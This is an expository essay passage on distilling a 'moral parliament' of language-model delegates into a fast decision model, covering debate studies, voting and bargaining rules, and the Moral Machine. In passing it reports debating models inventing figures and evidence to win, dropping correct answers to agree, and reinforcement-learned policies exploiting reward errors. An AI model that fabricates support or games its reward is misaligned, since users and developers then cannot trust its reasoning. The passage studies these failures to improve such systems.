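Each persona has a file that sets out its main principle, the questions it typically asks, its criteria for deciding and the arguments it must avoid. Six personas gave opening statements, wrote rebuttals and voted by secret ballot, with one vote each. Zohny then replaced two of them and ran the debate again.

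| Persona | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | Lottery | Lottery |
| Intensive-care nurse | Reassessment | Lottery |
| Consequentialist | Reassessment | Lottery |
| Virtue ethicist | Lottery | One-shot |
| Catholic bioethicist | Lottery | (absent) |
| Care ethicist | Lottery | (absent) |
| Kantian deontologist | (absent) | One-shot |
| Legal adviser | (absent) | Lottery |

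The lottery won 4–2 both times, so a student model trained on verdicts would get two identical examples. But the minority favored reallocating ventilators the first time and never reallocating them the second, a difference that only the full vote shares preserve. Three of the four personas who sat on both panels also changed their votes (the number is four in Zohny's abstract).

In the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics*, Zohny says the nurse changed sides because the legal adviser had explained the legal consequences of withdrawal. That is plausible, but each panel debated only once, and o3 was running at a setting that varies its answers. The nurse might also have switched if the first panel had debated again. Repeating each debate twenty times would have settled the question at little cost.

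The transcripts also show why a developer should be careful about training on reasons, since a student trained on these speeches would learn to invent numbers to support its arguments. The consequentialist first calculated that reassessment would save six to nine more people. In the second debate, it valued the lottery's benefits to public trust, staff retention and legal exposure at about 75 years of healthy life, enough to outweigh the lives lost. Zohny points out that such figures had no data or stated model behind them. The care ethicist cited studies that didn't support its claims.

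Several personas backed the lottery because they took it to rule out removing a ventilator for another patient's benefit, but its description doesn't mention withdrawal. Options need to settle every point the delegates are likely to care about, or the delegates may vote for a rule that differs from the written one. Because the four options were fixed, the nurse's proposal for a longer trial period before any withdrawal could not go to a vote. Zohny lists amendments and bargaining as future work, so ADEPT tests debate but not negotiation.

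### Discussion among identical models

Debate can shift moral judgments even if no participant represents a moral theory. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025), six models rated how acceptable it is to cause harm for a greater benefit, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each model answered alone, then in a pair or trio of copies that discussed the dilemma for up to six rounds and tried to reach a shared judgment.

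The groups were more willing to accept harm than models working alone. The shift was 0.31 in log-odds across all the dilemmas and 0.594 in personal ones, such as pushing someone to their death to save five others. There was no significant change in impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch that has the same effect. If a model working alone has a 30% chance of giving a rating of 5 or more, a shift of 0.594 multiplies the odds by 1.8 and raises that chance to about 44%. A shift of 0.31 raises it to about 37%.

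A utilitarian could welcome this as moral progress. Human groups show a similar shift, and one study cited by Keshmirian and colleagues attributes it to people paying more attention to consequences when they decide together. Perhaps discussion also helps models revise an overly squeamish first answer.

That is hard to believe, because the shift differed between models. GPT-4.1 groups became more willing to break a rule when the gain was large, while Llama 3.3 groups also became more favourable to some choices with the worst overall results, which a utilitarian would not consider insight. The features of an argument that make people more utilitarian, such as a focus on harm, didn't explain the change in the models. At least part of the shift looks like an artefact of putting models in a conversation.

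This matters for a parliament because the credences are supposed to decide how much influence the utilitarians have. If deliberation makes every delegate somewhat more utilitarian, the effect resembles giving the utilitarians extra seats. A student model trained on thousands of such verdicts would make the shift permanent, and its users could not distinguish that shift from the developer's considered credences.

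Keshmirian and colleagues' copies weren't delegates, and a firm Kantian prompt might resist the shift. To check this, the developer can fill every seat with Kantians, so that there is nothing to bargain over, and compare their verdict with that of a single Kantian delegate. If the assembly is more willing to push someone to their death, the procedure must be the cause. Letting one delegate reason alone for as long as the whole group talks would also be worthwhile, in case the shift comes from longer reflection rather than discussion.

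### How debates go wrong

Research on debates about questions with correct answers is discouraging. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, compared the accuracy of three small models' majority vote before and after two rounds of debate. On common-sense questions, debate lowered accuracy for every mix of models they tried. On a test of general knowledge, the accuracy of a group with one Llama and two weaker Mistral models fell from 40% to 28%. Debate improved most groups' accuracy on school mathematics. Models often gave up a correct answer after reading a wrong one, apparently because of a bias toward agreement.

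The goals in the prompts matter too. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) found that debaters told to win made up evidence and overstated their confidence. When debaters were told to reach consensus, they dropped important disagreements, and strong models abandoned correct judgments to agree with weaker ones. Asking debaters to fill gaps in each other's evidence, with software to check that their quotations were exact, gave better results than either goal.

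A parliament is prone to both failures because its delegates try both to win and to reach a deal. The check on quotations is easy to adapt, since the software can let delegates disagree about values but reject any factual claim that isn't in the case description. False consensus is harder to detect, but the recorded scores help. In the photographs case, the Kantian could expect 0.58 without a deal and rated the archive at 0.7, so voting for the archive made sense. If it had rated the archive at 0.5 and still voted for it, it would have given in without getting anything in return. A developer can run this comparison automatically on every verdict.

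Delegates that share an underlying model may also drift toward that model's own opinion. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, had three copies of a model discuss medical diagnoses, with each copy seeing one neighbour's previous answer. If the copies were only averaging their opinions, no copy could become more confident than the most confident one at the start. Some did, so Pokharel and Dantu added a hidden "anchor", an opinion that keeps pulling a copy whatever its neighbour writes:

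new opinion = old + α × (neighbour − old) + β × (anchor − old)

Here α is the pull of the neighbour and β the pull of the anchor. Suppose every copy starts by giving an option a 30% probability, the anchor is at 80%, and β is 0.34, the average estimate for Llama 3.1 70B. The neighbours agree, so only the anchor changes the probability, which rises to 47%, then 58%, then 66% over three rounds.

For Llama, anchors estimated from some runs predicted the changes in another run much better than averaging did. The evidence was weak for Qwen3, and for gpt-oss-20b the anchor made predictions worse. Drift toward the right answer is welcome in a diagnosis, but a similar drift in a moral debate would mean that a utilitarian, a Kantian and a virtue ethicist all move toward whatever the underlying model favours. Zohny suspects something like this in ADEPT, where o3 played every persona and the lottery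 won both times. Running a sample of sessions with a different underlying model would show whether the verdicts depend on the model.

### Speaking order and wording

Models take longer to debate in turn than simultaneously, and they also reach different verdicts. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate 1,000 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When GPT and Claude answered at the same time, GPT changed its first verdict in only 3.1% of debates. When they took turns, GPT tended to adopt Claude's verdict. Nearly 90% of debates ended in the first round if Claude spoke first, compared with about 40% if GPT did.

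In three-way debates, GPT steered more than 70% of cases toward clearing the author when it spoke first and Claude spoke last, but this effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. These models are now old, they weren't representing moral theories, and each debate ran only once. Still, a utilitarian delegate that always speaks first could gain an advantage that its credence doesn't justify. Randomizing the speaking order turns that bias into noise, which training can average out. Having delegates write their first proposals simultaneously removes the bias from the opening round.

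Wording itself affects the verdicts. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), four models judged 2,939 disputes from the same forum, first as written and then in altered versions that kept the conflict the same.

| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (same prompt repeated) | 4–13%, depending on the model |
| Trivial edits, such as a different location | 7.5% |
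| A line of self-justification, social proof or similar | 10.8% |
| Retelling from a different point of view | 24.3% |
| Same instructions, moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |

The other rows need to be read against the first. Trivial edits changed no more verdicts than asking again did, so they seem harmless. A new point of view changed far more. Models built to reason at length also changed their verdicts, at an overall rate of 19.4% when the layout of the prompt changed.

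For an agent's decisions, the obvious risk is describing a case in the wrong voice. If the training sessions describe the photographs case in the third person ("an agent finds a folder") but the fast model receives it as a request from an impatient manager, the model may in effect be answering a different question. Each case should therefore go through sessions in more than one voice, including the one the agent will encounter.

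### Paying for checks, and using them

A developer can estimate how often verdicts change by rechecking a random sample of cases. Rechecking every case several times would multiply the cost of the data. If the developer has 20,000 cases, it could hold six extra sessions on each of 500: two exact repeats, two with a new speaking order and two with new wording. At five cents a session, this adds $150 to a bill of $1,000. If 20% of verdicts change, the estimate would be accurate to within about 3.5 percentage points. The developer could save more by holding full debates only when the delegates' first answers are uncertain.

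Keeping the unstable cases and averaging their vote shares over all the sessions is better than discarding them, because the student then learns that they are close. Discarding them would also bias the data. In the forum study, verdicts that nobody was at fault changed 54% of the time under altered wording, while verdicts against the other party changed only 8.9% of the time. The stable cases alone would therefore contain a far higher share of verdicts that blame someone than the full set does.

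The developer also should not train the delegates to pass the checks. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small model by having it judge its own moral arguments and rewarding the better ones. This made the model more decisive but did not improve its judgment. After training, reversing the order of two options changed its verdict in 6.6% of ambiguous cases, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it accepted the user's framing of a problem more often.

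Human answers are only of limited help in judging whether a stable verdict is good. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three people chose the preferable action in 100 everyday dilemmas, and each pair agreed 65% to 69% of the time. They agreed at least 94% of the time about which action was best for the person described. This suggests that people can check the facts and interests in a case fairly reliably, and a developer could ask them to do so before a session starts. Their disagreement about what to do is a reason to record vote shares, since a single label would hide it.

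### Choosing the cases

The simplest source of cases is a log of the agent's actions, which gives the student the right mix of ordinary decisions but almost no rare ones. If a certain kind of emergency comes up once in 10,000 actions, 20,000 randomly chosen cases will contain about two examples, with a 14% chance of containing none. Writing 200 such cases on purpose would add only $10 in session costs, but it is difficult to think of the emergency beforehand.

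The developer should also record how much more common the rare cases are in the training data than in real use. If the data contains 200 examples of rare cases and a random sample of real use of the same size would contain two, those cases are overrepresented by a factor of 100. The developer can then give each example less weight in training when the aim is to match everyday behaviour, and full weight when a mistake would be disastrous.

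Language models can write cases in bulk. For an experiment on persuasion, *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) generated 600 dilemmas and kept 60, using three models from two companies to avoid the habits of any one model. The prompt specified several people with conflicting interests, some practical constraints and no obviously correct answer. Such cases suit a study of persuasion, but a fast model trained only on hard dilemmas might treat routine requests, such as renaming a file, as dilemmas too, so it also needs thousands of ordinary cases in which every delegate agrees.

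Novels are a richer source. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues had a model find conflicts between two duties in four classic works and translate them into logic. A program then checked that the character could fulfil either duty but not both, and 156 of 185 candidates passed. The filter was meant to stop models from resolving the conflicts with an easy compromise. It would be harmful when distilling a parliament, which deliberates in order to find compromises, because a student model trained only on these cases would learn that there is never a third option.

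The same program could sort cases instead of rejecting them. Some of the 29 rejects may be badly written conflicts, but others may be cases where a character could satisfy both duties, and the developer would want plenty of those. Pairs of cases that differ in one important detail would also be useful. For example, in one version of the photographs case, the former employee has copies of everything, while in the other, the folder holds the only pictures of a child who has died. If the parliament's verdict changes between the two, the student can learn directly that this detail matters, which thousands of unrelated examples could only suggest.

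## Voting on single cases or on a whole policy

Each session described so far settles one case. A developer who runs 20,000 sessions and trains a model on the verdicts gets a policy for all those cases, but the delegates never voted on that policy as a whole and might have agreed on a better one if they had.

Suppose an agent has 60% credence in theory T1 and 40% in theory T2, and faces two kinds of decision, X and Y, equally often. In X, the agent chooses between option *a*, worth 1 under T1, and option *b*, worth 10 under T2. In Y, the choice is between option *c*, worth 10 under T1, and option *d*, worth 1 under T2. Each option is worth 0 under the other theory. T1 and T2 have separate scales, so a 10 under T1 can't be compared with a 10 under T2.

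| How the parliament decides | X | Y | T1 gets | T2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate votes, most votes wins | *a* | *c* | 11 | 0 |
| Separate lotteries (on average) | *a* 60%, *b* 40% | *c* 60%, *d* 40% | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| A trade across both decisions | *b* | *c* | 10 | 10 |

In the trade, T1's delegates give up the decision they care little about and keep the one they care about most. They will agree to this only if they think a lottery will decide, as in proportional chances voting. If the option with the most votes always won, T1 would get 11 without the trade and 10 with it.

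A session on X alone can't produce the trade, because T2's delegates have nothing to offer in return for *b*. Every X session ends 60 to 40 for *a*, and every Y session ends 60 to 40 for *c*. A student trained on these verdicts learns to choose *a* and *c*, and more sessions like these would only make it more confident. The vote shares don't reveal the trade, since they are the same for both decisions. The delegates' scores could, but only if each delegate uses one scale for all its cases. If it always gives its favourite 1 and the alternative 0, X and Y look identical. Asking delegates to score every option against the same few reference cases would avoid this.

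### The dilemma of scale

With two theories, majority voting at least produces the best result according to one of them, but with three it can produce a result that is worse according to all of them than rejecting every proposal. Suppose three theories have equal credence and three proposals come up for a vote one after another. Each proposal has a value of 1 under two of the theories and −10 under the third, which is a different theory each time. Every proposal passes by two to one. The total under each theory is 1 + 1 − 10 = −8, whereas rejecting all three proposals would have given 0.

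Newberry and Ord see this as one half of a dilemma. A parliament that votes on decisions one at a time can choose a sequence that every theory ranks below another available sequence. The problem shrinks as more decisions go into a single vote, and disappears if one vote covers everything the agent will ever do. But nobody could hold that vote, because even twenty kinds of case with three options each allow about 3.5 billion policies.

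The dilemma also arises when theories bargain instead of voting. In *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the theories' gains, each raised to the power of the credence in that theory. If X and Y are settled by separate lotteries when bargaining fails, this solution selects *b* and *c* only when the theories bargain over both decisions together.

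In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She splits her credence equally between a utilitarian theory, on which the donation matters most, and common-sense morality, on which not killing matters most. If she bargains over each choice separately, she flips a fair coin both times. If she bargains over them together, she lets the two die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk, a combination that scores 9 on a scale from −10 to 10 on both theories.

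They consider this a serious problem, because any choice of how much to bundle seems arbitrary. Maximising expected choiceworthiness avoids the problem as long as the moral issues are separable. In their 2019 draft they tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of that rule, but they leave the question open in the published article.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, reply that the choice needn't be arbitrary. In their account, each theory owns a share of the agent's resources in proportion to its credence and can make contracts with the others. The theories bargain over whatever plans the agent can decide on now. Nobody can decide on a plan for the rest of their life, but Jenny can easily decide on both of her choices at once, so she should.

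By that test, a developer should bundle far more than a person would. Training a fast model is one decision about how it will act in thousands of cases, whereas an agent that convenes a live parliament over a payment decides only about that payment. The test doesn't set an exact limit on bundling, because Kaczmarek and colleagues leave open what counts as being able to decide on something. A developer also can't bundle cases it hasn't thought of.

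### Spreading influence over a sequence

Real lotteries would give T2 some influence without any bundling, but they are dangerous when an agent makes many decisions. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, imagine a theory with 0.1% credence that favours an action every other theory considers catastrophic, such as shutting down the whole internet. With a lottery at each step, the agent has a 63% chance of taking that action within 1,000 steps. A single lottery over whole policies would reduce the danger, but many teams deploy agents, and each change of credences would require another draw.

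They built two rules that let a theory use its influence where it has most at stake. In Nash voting, every theory gets the same budget of votes for an episode, which is one run of the task. At each step, it casts some of those votes for or against the available actions. The software multiplies each theory's votes by its credence and carries out the action with the highest total. Each theory has a neural network that learns how to cast its votes by playing against the other theories' networks.

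In the example, this process never settles, even though it seems ideal for reaching the trade. After weighting by credence, T1 has 0.6 to spend across X and Y, and T2 has 0.4. T1 can respond to any split of T2's votes by outbidding T2 on both decisions, while T2 can respond to any split of T1's votes by putting all of its own on one decision and winning it. So one of them always has a reason to change its split.

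Variance voting removes the strategy. The software works out each theory's votes from what the theory actually values:

vote = credence × (Q − average Q) / σ

Q is the expected total value under a theory if the agent takes an action now and then follows its joint policy. The average is over the available actions, and σ measures the typical spread of the theory's Q values across the decisions the agent meets. In the example, σ is about 3.6 for both theories. On X, T1 casts 0.08 votes for *a* and T2 casts 0.56 for *b*. On Y, T1 casts 0.84 for *c* and T2 casts 0.06 for *d*. Variance voting therefore chooses *b* and *c*, the same result as the trade, without negotiation. This works only because σ covers both decisions. If the software measured σ separately for each decision, both theories would vote at full strength on each, and T1 would win both.

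Ecoffet and Lehman tested the rules on versions of the trolley problem set in gridworlds, which are small maps of squares that an agent moves around. A runaway trolley will hit a group of people unless the agent diverts or blocks it, and doing either harms someone else. Utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, while deontology counts only harm that the agent causes.

| Test | Nash voting | Variance voting |
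|---|---|---|
| Divert the trolley or do nothing | The theory with more credence wins, however many people are at risk | The number of people at risk matters |
| A compromise is available | Almost never chosen | Chosen when credences are fairly close |
| A disaster that neither theory wants is also possible | No effect | Often changes the decision |

When theories faced only one decision, Nash voting ignored the stakes because they had no reason to save votes. When an episode contained two trolley problems and the stakes of the second were unknown, theories held back votes on the first if its stakes were low. This is some evidence for bundling decisions, though the training was unstable.

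In the second test, the agent could push a large man onto the track, divert the trolley toward two people, or do nothing. With five people on the main track, these options scored −1, −2 and −5 under utilitarianism and −4, −1 and 0 under deontology. Diverting the trolley ranks second under both theories. If we apply the variance formula to this choice alone, diverting wins when credence in utilitarianism is between 25% and 75%. Under Nash voting, the theory with more credence could put its whole budget behind its top-ranked option.

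The third test exposed the main weakness of variance voting. The added disaster scored −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for deontology. Neither theory would recommend it, but it greatly increased the spread of utilitarian values, which weakened the utilitarian vote on everything else. With five people on the main track, and again measuring the spread on this choice alone, diverting the trolley requires more than 50% credence in utilitarianism without the disaster and about 89% with it.

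A developer could easily cause the same distortion by adding extra emergencies to the training cases. If those emergencies matter far more under one theory than under the others, that theory's votes on ordinary cases lose strength. The developer should therefore calculate σ with each kind of case weighted by how often it occurs in real use.

A fourth test showed that voting step by step can produce an outcome no theory favors. The agent had to lie to a guard before it could push the large man. With a standard learning method, utilitarianism voted for the lie as if it would also control the next step. Deontology then outvoted it, so the agent lied but did not push the man. Both of Ecoffet and Lehman's rules largely avoided this because each theory learned from what the agent actually did next. Language-model delegates could make the same mistake, so a case description should specify how later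 steps will be decided.

These experiments illustrate how the rules work, but they are weaker evidence that the rules are reliable. Ecoffet and Lehman used simple reward functions as the theories and trained each variant once. Nash voting often failed to settle, and for unstable runs they picked the plot that looked closest to an equilibrium. They also constructed a case in which their variance-voting algorithm can never settle, because each choice changes which decisions come up later, and the resulting change in σ reverses the choice.

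They trained the networks with many different credences as inputs, so a designer could change the credences later without retraining. A fast model trained this way might not need a new set of sessions every time the developer's moral views shifted, which could save the developer a lot of money.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) extended the problem to planning, where an algorithm searches through sequences of actions and compares how the outcomes rate under several moral theories. The test case was whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it.

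Another approach is to give each group its way on a share of the decisions proportional to its size. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, study rules which guarantee that if 40% of voters always agree, they will approve of at least 40% of the decisions. One of these rules works round by round, while others require the number of rounds or all the votes in advance. Chandak and colleagues suggest that such rules could simulate the bargaining in a moral parliament.

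Their voters only approve or disapprove, so the rules can't account for which decisions matter most. Suppose there are five X decisions and five Y decisions, and T2 is entitled to four of the ten. If all four are X decisions, T2 gets 40 and T1 gets 51. If all four are Y decisions, T2 gets 4 and T1 gets 15. Both results satisfy the 40% requirement, but the second is far worse for both theories.

### Cycles and the student that scores options

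Voting on single cases also allows a parliament's verdicts to form a cycle. In an example from Newberry and Ord, three theories each have a third of the delegates and rank three options as follows.

| Option | T1 | T2 | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | best | worst | second |
| B | second | best | worst |
| C | worst | second | best |

Between A and B, A wins with two thirds of the vote. B beats C by the same margin, and C beats A. The parliament's preferences are intransitive, meaning they form a cycle.

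A student that gives each option a fixed score can't copy this cycle. It would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A, which is impossible, so it will get at least one of the three pairs wrong no matter how many sessions it learns from. A student that reads both options together and picks a winner could learn the cycle.

The scoring student loses some fidelity, but I think it usually repairs the agent's behaviour. An agent that follows the cycle can start with A, switch to C, then to B, then back to A. If each switch means moving files or money, the agent has moved them three times and ended up where it began.

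With this repair, the verdict that the student drops may depend on which pair was rarest in its training data rather than on anything the delegates said. The developer should therefore look for cycles in the records and hold a session on all three options at once. If the cycle is perfectly balanced, that session may end in a tie, but then any of the three options is defensible as long as the agent chooses it consistently.

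The other drawback is that it is hard to avoid fanaticism without allowing cycles. Newberry and Ord cite the philosopher Nick Beckstead's result that every approach to empirical uncertainty is either too reckless about tiny chances of enormous stakes, too timid about them, or intransitive. If the same holds for moral uncertainty, a student model without cycles must be too reckless or too timid in some cases. This may never matter for a fast model that handles only ordinary cases.

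A fixed set of scores could also side with the same theory every time. An arrow can represent each theory, with its direction showing how much weight the theory gives to each feature of an option. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, found that simply averaging the arrows to combine the theories gives a minority less than its proportional share of disputed cases. Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, proved that an average based on the angles between the arrows gives every group at least its proportional share in the long run, if the options' features are spread evenly in all directions.

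Suppose a 60% theory and a 40% theory point 170 degrees apart. The ordinary average agrees with the minority on 16% of pairs of options, while the angular average agrees with it on 43%. So a scoring student doesn't have to ignore a minority, though fixed scores can still leave some people poorly served. Baharav and colleagues also tested the angular average on kidney allocation data, which they reduced to two features to increase disagreement. It agreed with the worst-served of 404 people on less than 1% of pairs. That was more than a proportional share, but a voting rule that could adjust to each batch of options agreed with its worst-served person on about 19%.

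### Putting a policy to the vote

If each theory's values add up across cases, delegates can find good trades by bargaining only over the theories' weights, without comparing billions of policies. This works because any policy that can't be improved for every theory at once corresponds, apart from ties, to a fixed set of weights. The developer multiplies each theory's score by its weight and chooses the option with the highest total. In the example, *b* and *c* win as long as T1's weight is between a tenth of T2's and ten times T2's, so the delegates only need to agree roughly on the weights.

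This looks like maximising expected choiceworthiness, but the weights come from negotiation rather than from a claim about how the theories' units compare. The resulting policy has no cycles, so a student that scores options can represent it. The developer would still hold ordinary sessions to discover compromises, such as archiving the photographs, and then use the agreed weights to choose among the options.

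The trade depends on how often each kind of case arises. If X became more than about 6.7 times as common as Y, T1 would do better under separate lotteries, and its delegates would want to renegotiate. A theory with absolute rules may refuse any trade that breaks them. A Kantian who believes lying is always wrong won't accept a lie in one case in return for ten honest answers elsewhere, so the delegates can trade only on matters where no such rule applies.

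A traded verdict is also harder to justify to the people it affects. Someone who loses out because the agent chose *b* could point out that 60% of the delegates preferred *a*, and may get no benefit from what the agent does on Y. I think this is a good reason not to allow trades on decisions that could seriously harm one person, even if every delegate would accept the trade.

Live sessions can also undo a trade. If the fast model escalates an X case and the parliament considers it in isolation, T1's delegates will vote for *a* while still getting *c* from the fast model on every Y case. The live parliament therefore has to start from the agreed weights, so that T1 still makes its concession on X cases.

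## Training a fast model on the verdicts

The developer has a file of cases, options, votes and scores, whether the delegates vote case by case or agree on weights for a whole policy. The fast model has to generalize from that file to cases the parliament never considered. The kind of model partly determines how well and how quickly it can do this.

### Four kinds of student

| Student | Input | Output | Rough time per decision |
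|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring function | A list of features for each option | A number for each option | Well under a millisecond |
| Permit-or-block classifier | The situation and one proposed action | The probability that the parliament would permit the action | Tens of milliseconds |
| Reward for reinforcement learning | A situation and an action, during training only | A score that trains a separate policy | About a millisecond for a small policy |
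| Language model that answers directly | The case in words | An option in words, with or without reasons | About a second for 50 tokens, five seconds for 300 |

The times are estimates for current hardware and assume, as before, that a language model writes 60 tokens a second.

A scoring function needs a person or another program to describe each option by its features. For the former employee's photographs, these could include whether the files are personal, whether the agent can undo the action and how much space it frees. The function multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds the results and picks the option with the highest total. Anyone can inspect the weights. But if no feature records that the folder holds the only pictures of a child who has died, that fact can't affect the decision.

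A classifier can read the case as text, so nobody has to choose features, and it can screen the actions of an agent that another company built. It could block the deletion but not suggest the archive instead. The agent would then try something else, and after enough attempts the classifier might wrongly permit a new action, or the same action described differently.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, with a reward for good actions. If the reward comes from the parliament's verdicts, the trained policy needs neither the parliament nor the reward when it acts. The policy can also learn to plan ahead, for example by asking employees to collect their files before they leave, so that the dilemma never comes up. But it tends to exploit any mistake in the reward that it comes across during training.

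A language model that answers directly is usually the slowest type of student model, but it can suggest a compromise that nobody listed as an option. A developer can also combine types by having a language model propose a few options and a scoring function choose among them.

### Written principles and votes

Training one model on another model's judgments is already common. The best-known method is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. The developer writes a list of principles. A model drafts an answer, criticises it using one of the principles and rewrites it, and the developer trains the model on the rewritten answers. A model then picks which of two new answers fits the principles better, and the developer uses many such choices to train a reward model for reinforcement learning.

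A parliament can replace the written principles at the step where a model compares two answers, and the later steps stay the same. The main change is how conflicts between principles are settled. If the written principles call for both honesty and kindness, the judging model has to decide how much each matters in a given case, and nobody sees the weights it uses. With a parliament, the developer sets the weights openly by allotting seats. The vote also records how divided the delegates were.

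At the prices used earlier, applying a text costs about 0.1 cents when a model reads 1,000 tokens and names the better answer. A parliament session costs about fifty times as much. People can also correct a bad principle in the text by editing a sentence. A developer who dislikes a parliament's verdict can change the seats or a delegate's prompt, but the effect on other verdicts is hard to predict.

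### The Moral Machine

The earliest system that resembles a distilled parliament took its votes from people. Visitors to the Moral Machine website saw a self-driving car with failed brakes that had to kill one of two groups, and chose which outcome they preferred. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18,254,285 of these choices, made by 1,303,778 people, to build a rule that a car could apply immediately. They did this in four steps:

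1. Collect comparisons from each voter, about 14 on average.
2. Fit a model of each voter's preferences.
3. Combine all the voters' models into one summary model.
4. When a dilemma arises, use the summary model to choose among the available options.

Each option has 23 features. They cover whether the people involved are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many there are of each of 20 types (such as a pregnant woman, a male athlete or a dog), and the total number. A voter's model is a list of weights, one per feature, and an option's score is the weighted sum of its features. The model treats people as slightly inconsistent, so the chance that a voter prefers option x to option z depends on the gap between the scores:

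P(x over z) = Φ(score of x − score of z)

Φ uses the bell curve to turn the gap into a probability. Suppose a voter's weights are 0.5 for each person saved and −0.7 if those people were crossing illegally. Saving two passengers scores 1.0 and saving three jaywalkers scores 0.8. The gap is 0.2, so the voter saves the passengers 58% of the time.

The summary model is the plain average of all 1.3 million lists of weights. The car uses these average weights to score each option and chooses the one with the highest score. Noothigattu and his co-authors added this step because a car may have only a split second to decide, which they considered too short to consult millions of voter models. They intended the system for dilemmas where every technical way out has failed and the law does not settle the matter.

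With today's hardware, the averaging may not be necessary. Scoring one option with every voter's weights takes about 30 million multiplications, which a modern AI processor can do in a few milliseconds. A parliament of five theories would need only 115 multiplications. So a developer could train a separate scoring function for each theory and count the votes when making each decision. This keeps the vote shares and lets the developer change the credences without retraining. But these functions would capture only each theory's position before bargaining. Training them on how the delegates voted after bargaining would include the compromises, but the developer would then need to run new sessions after changing the credences, since a different allocation of seats might lead to different deals.

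### When voting rules agree

Different voting rules can give different winners from the same votes. Suppose 40 delegates rank A first, B second and C last, 35 rank C first, then B, then A, and 25 rank B first, then C, then A. If the option with the most first choices wins, A wins with 40. But in head-to-head votes, B would beat A 60 to 40 and C 65 to 35.

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that this can't happen within their summary model. Their theorem covers every voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never makes an option do worse because some voters ranked it higher. These rules include counting first choices, the Borda count (which awards points for each place in a ranking) and the Copeland rule (which counts head-to-head victories). Under all of them, the option with the highest average score wins or ties for first. The car can therefore choose that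 option without running an election, and the designer doesn't have to defend a choice of voting rule.

The proof compares each ranking that places A above B with the ranking produced by swapping the two and leaving everything else in place. If A has the higher average score, the original ranking is at least as likely as the swapped one. This holds for every such pair, so B never has an advantage that would lead a reasonable voting rule to rank it above A.

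The argument makes the strong assumption that all the rankings come from a single model, in which each option has one underlying score plus random variation that is independent across options and equally large for all of them. Voters then differ only by chance, as if each were taking a noisy measurement of the same thing. The 100 delegates above don't fit this model, because A is both their most common first choice and their most common last choice. A parliament exists to handle that kind of disagreement, but the averaging removes it before the theorem applies.

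*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé, 2022) proves a similar result under weaker conditions. One version requires only that the head-to-head majorities never form a cycle. Every rule that respects those majorities then includes the head-to-head winner, B in the example, among its choices. Counting first choices still elects A, so the weaker assumption brings fewer voting rules into agreement. This version doesn't apply when the rankings of three theories produce a majority cycle.

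The single score does have the practical benefit that removing a losing option never changes the winner. This isn't true of some voting rules, such as the Borda count. Suppose half the voters rank five options x, u, v, y, w and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. Under the Borda count, x wins. If u and v drop out, y wins, though no voter has changed their mind about x and y. An agent using the Borda count could therefore act inconsistently if its software sometimes lists a few extra losing options.

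### How accurate the summary was

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the averaging step on 3,000 dilemmas built from the Moral Machine data. For comparison, they picked voters at random, drew a ranking from each one's model and applied the Borda count. The summary model chose the same option as this vote 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten.

These figures measure how closely the summary matches the voter models, not how closely it matches what 1.3 million people would have chosen, which nobody knows. In a simulation with 20 artificial voters, ten features and five options, models fitted to 30 comparisons per voter led to the correct winner 84.3% of the time, and 100 comparisons raised this to 92.4%. With 20 features, the rates fell to 74.6% and 88.2%. The website's visitors made about 14 comparisons each, fewer than the number of weights in each model. Noothigattu and colleagues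 expect much of the resulting noise to cancel out across so many voters.

A parliament of language models would have the opposite problem. Each delegate can answer thousands of comparisons, so its weights would be well estimated, but there are only a few theories and they disagree sharply. Averaging three or five opposed theories is a harder test than the simulations, where the voters' weights were scattered around a common average and the summary grew more accurate as the number of voters rose, reaching 93.9%.

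Suppose two delegates give a feature a weight of −1, a third gives it +3, and they vote between two options that differ only in whether they have that feature. The first two each choose the option with the feature 16% of the time and the third almost always does, so it gets 44% of the vote and loses. But the summary model picks it because the average weight is positive.

The third delegate wins because its weights are larger, and the size of the weights reflects how consistently a delegate answers. If a delegate were perfectly consistent, its weights could grow without limit during fitting. The developer could rescale every delegate's weights to the same overall size, but that brings back the problem of intertheoretic comparisons.

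The voters in this system were members of the public who answered alone, usually with little information about the dilemmas. The study shows that a simple formula can reproduce a very large vote of this kind quite closely. It can't show whether a formula can reproduce a negotiation, because the voters didn't represent moral theories, discuss the cases or suggest new options.

### Rewards from five moral outlooks

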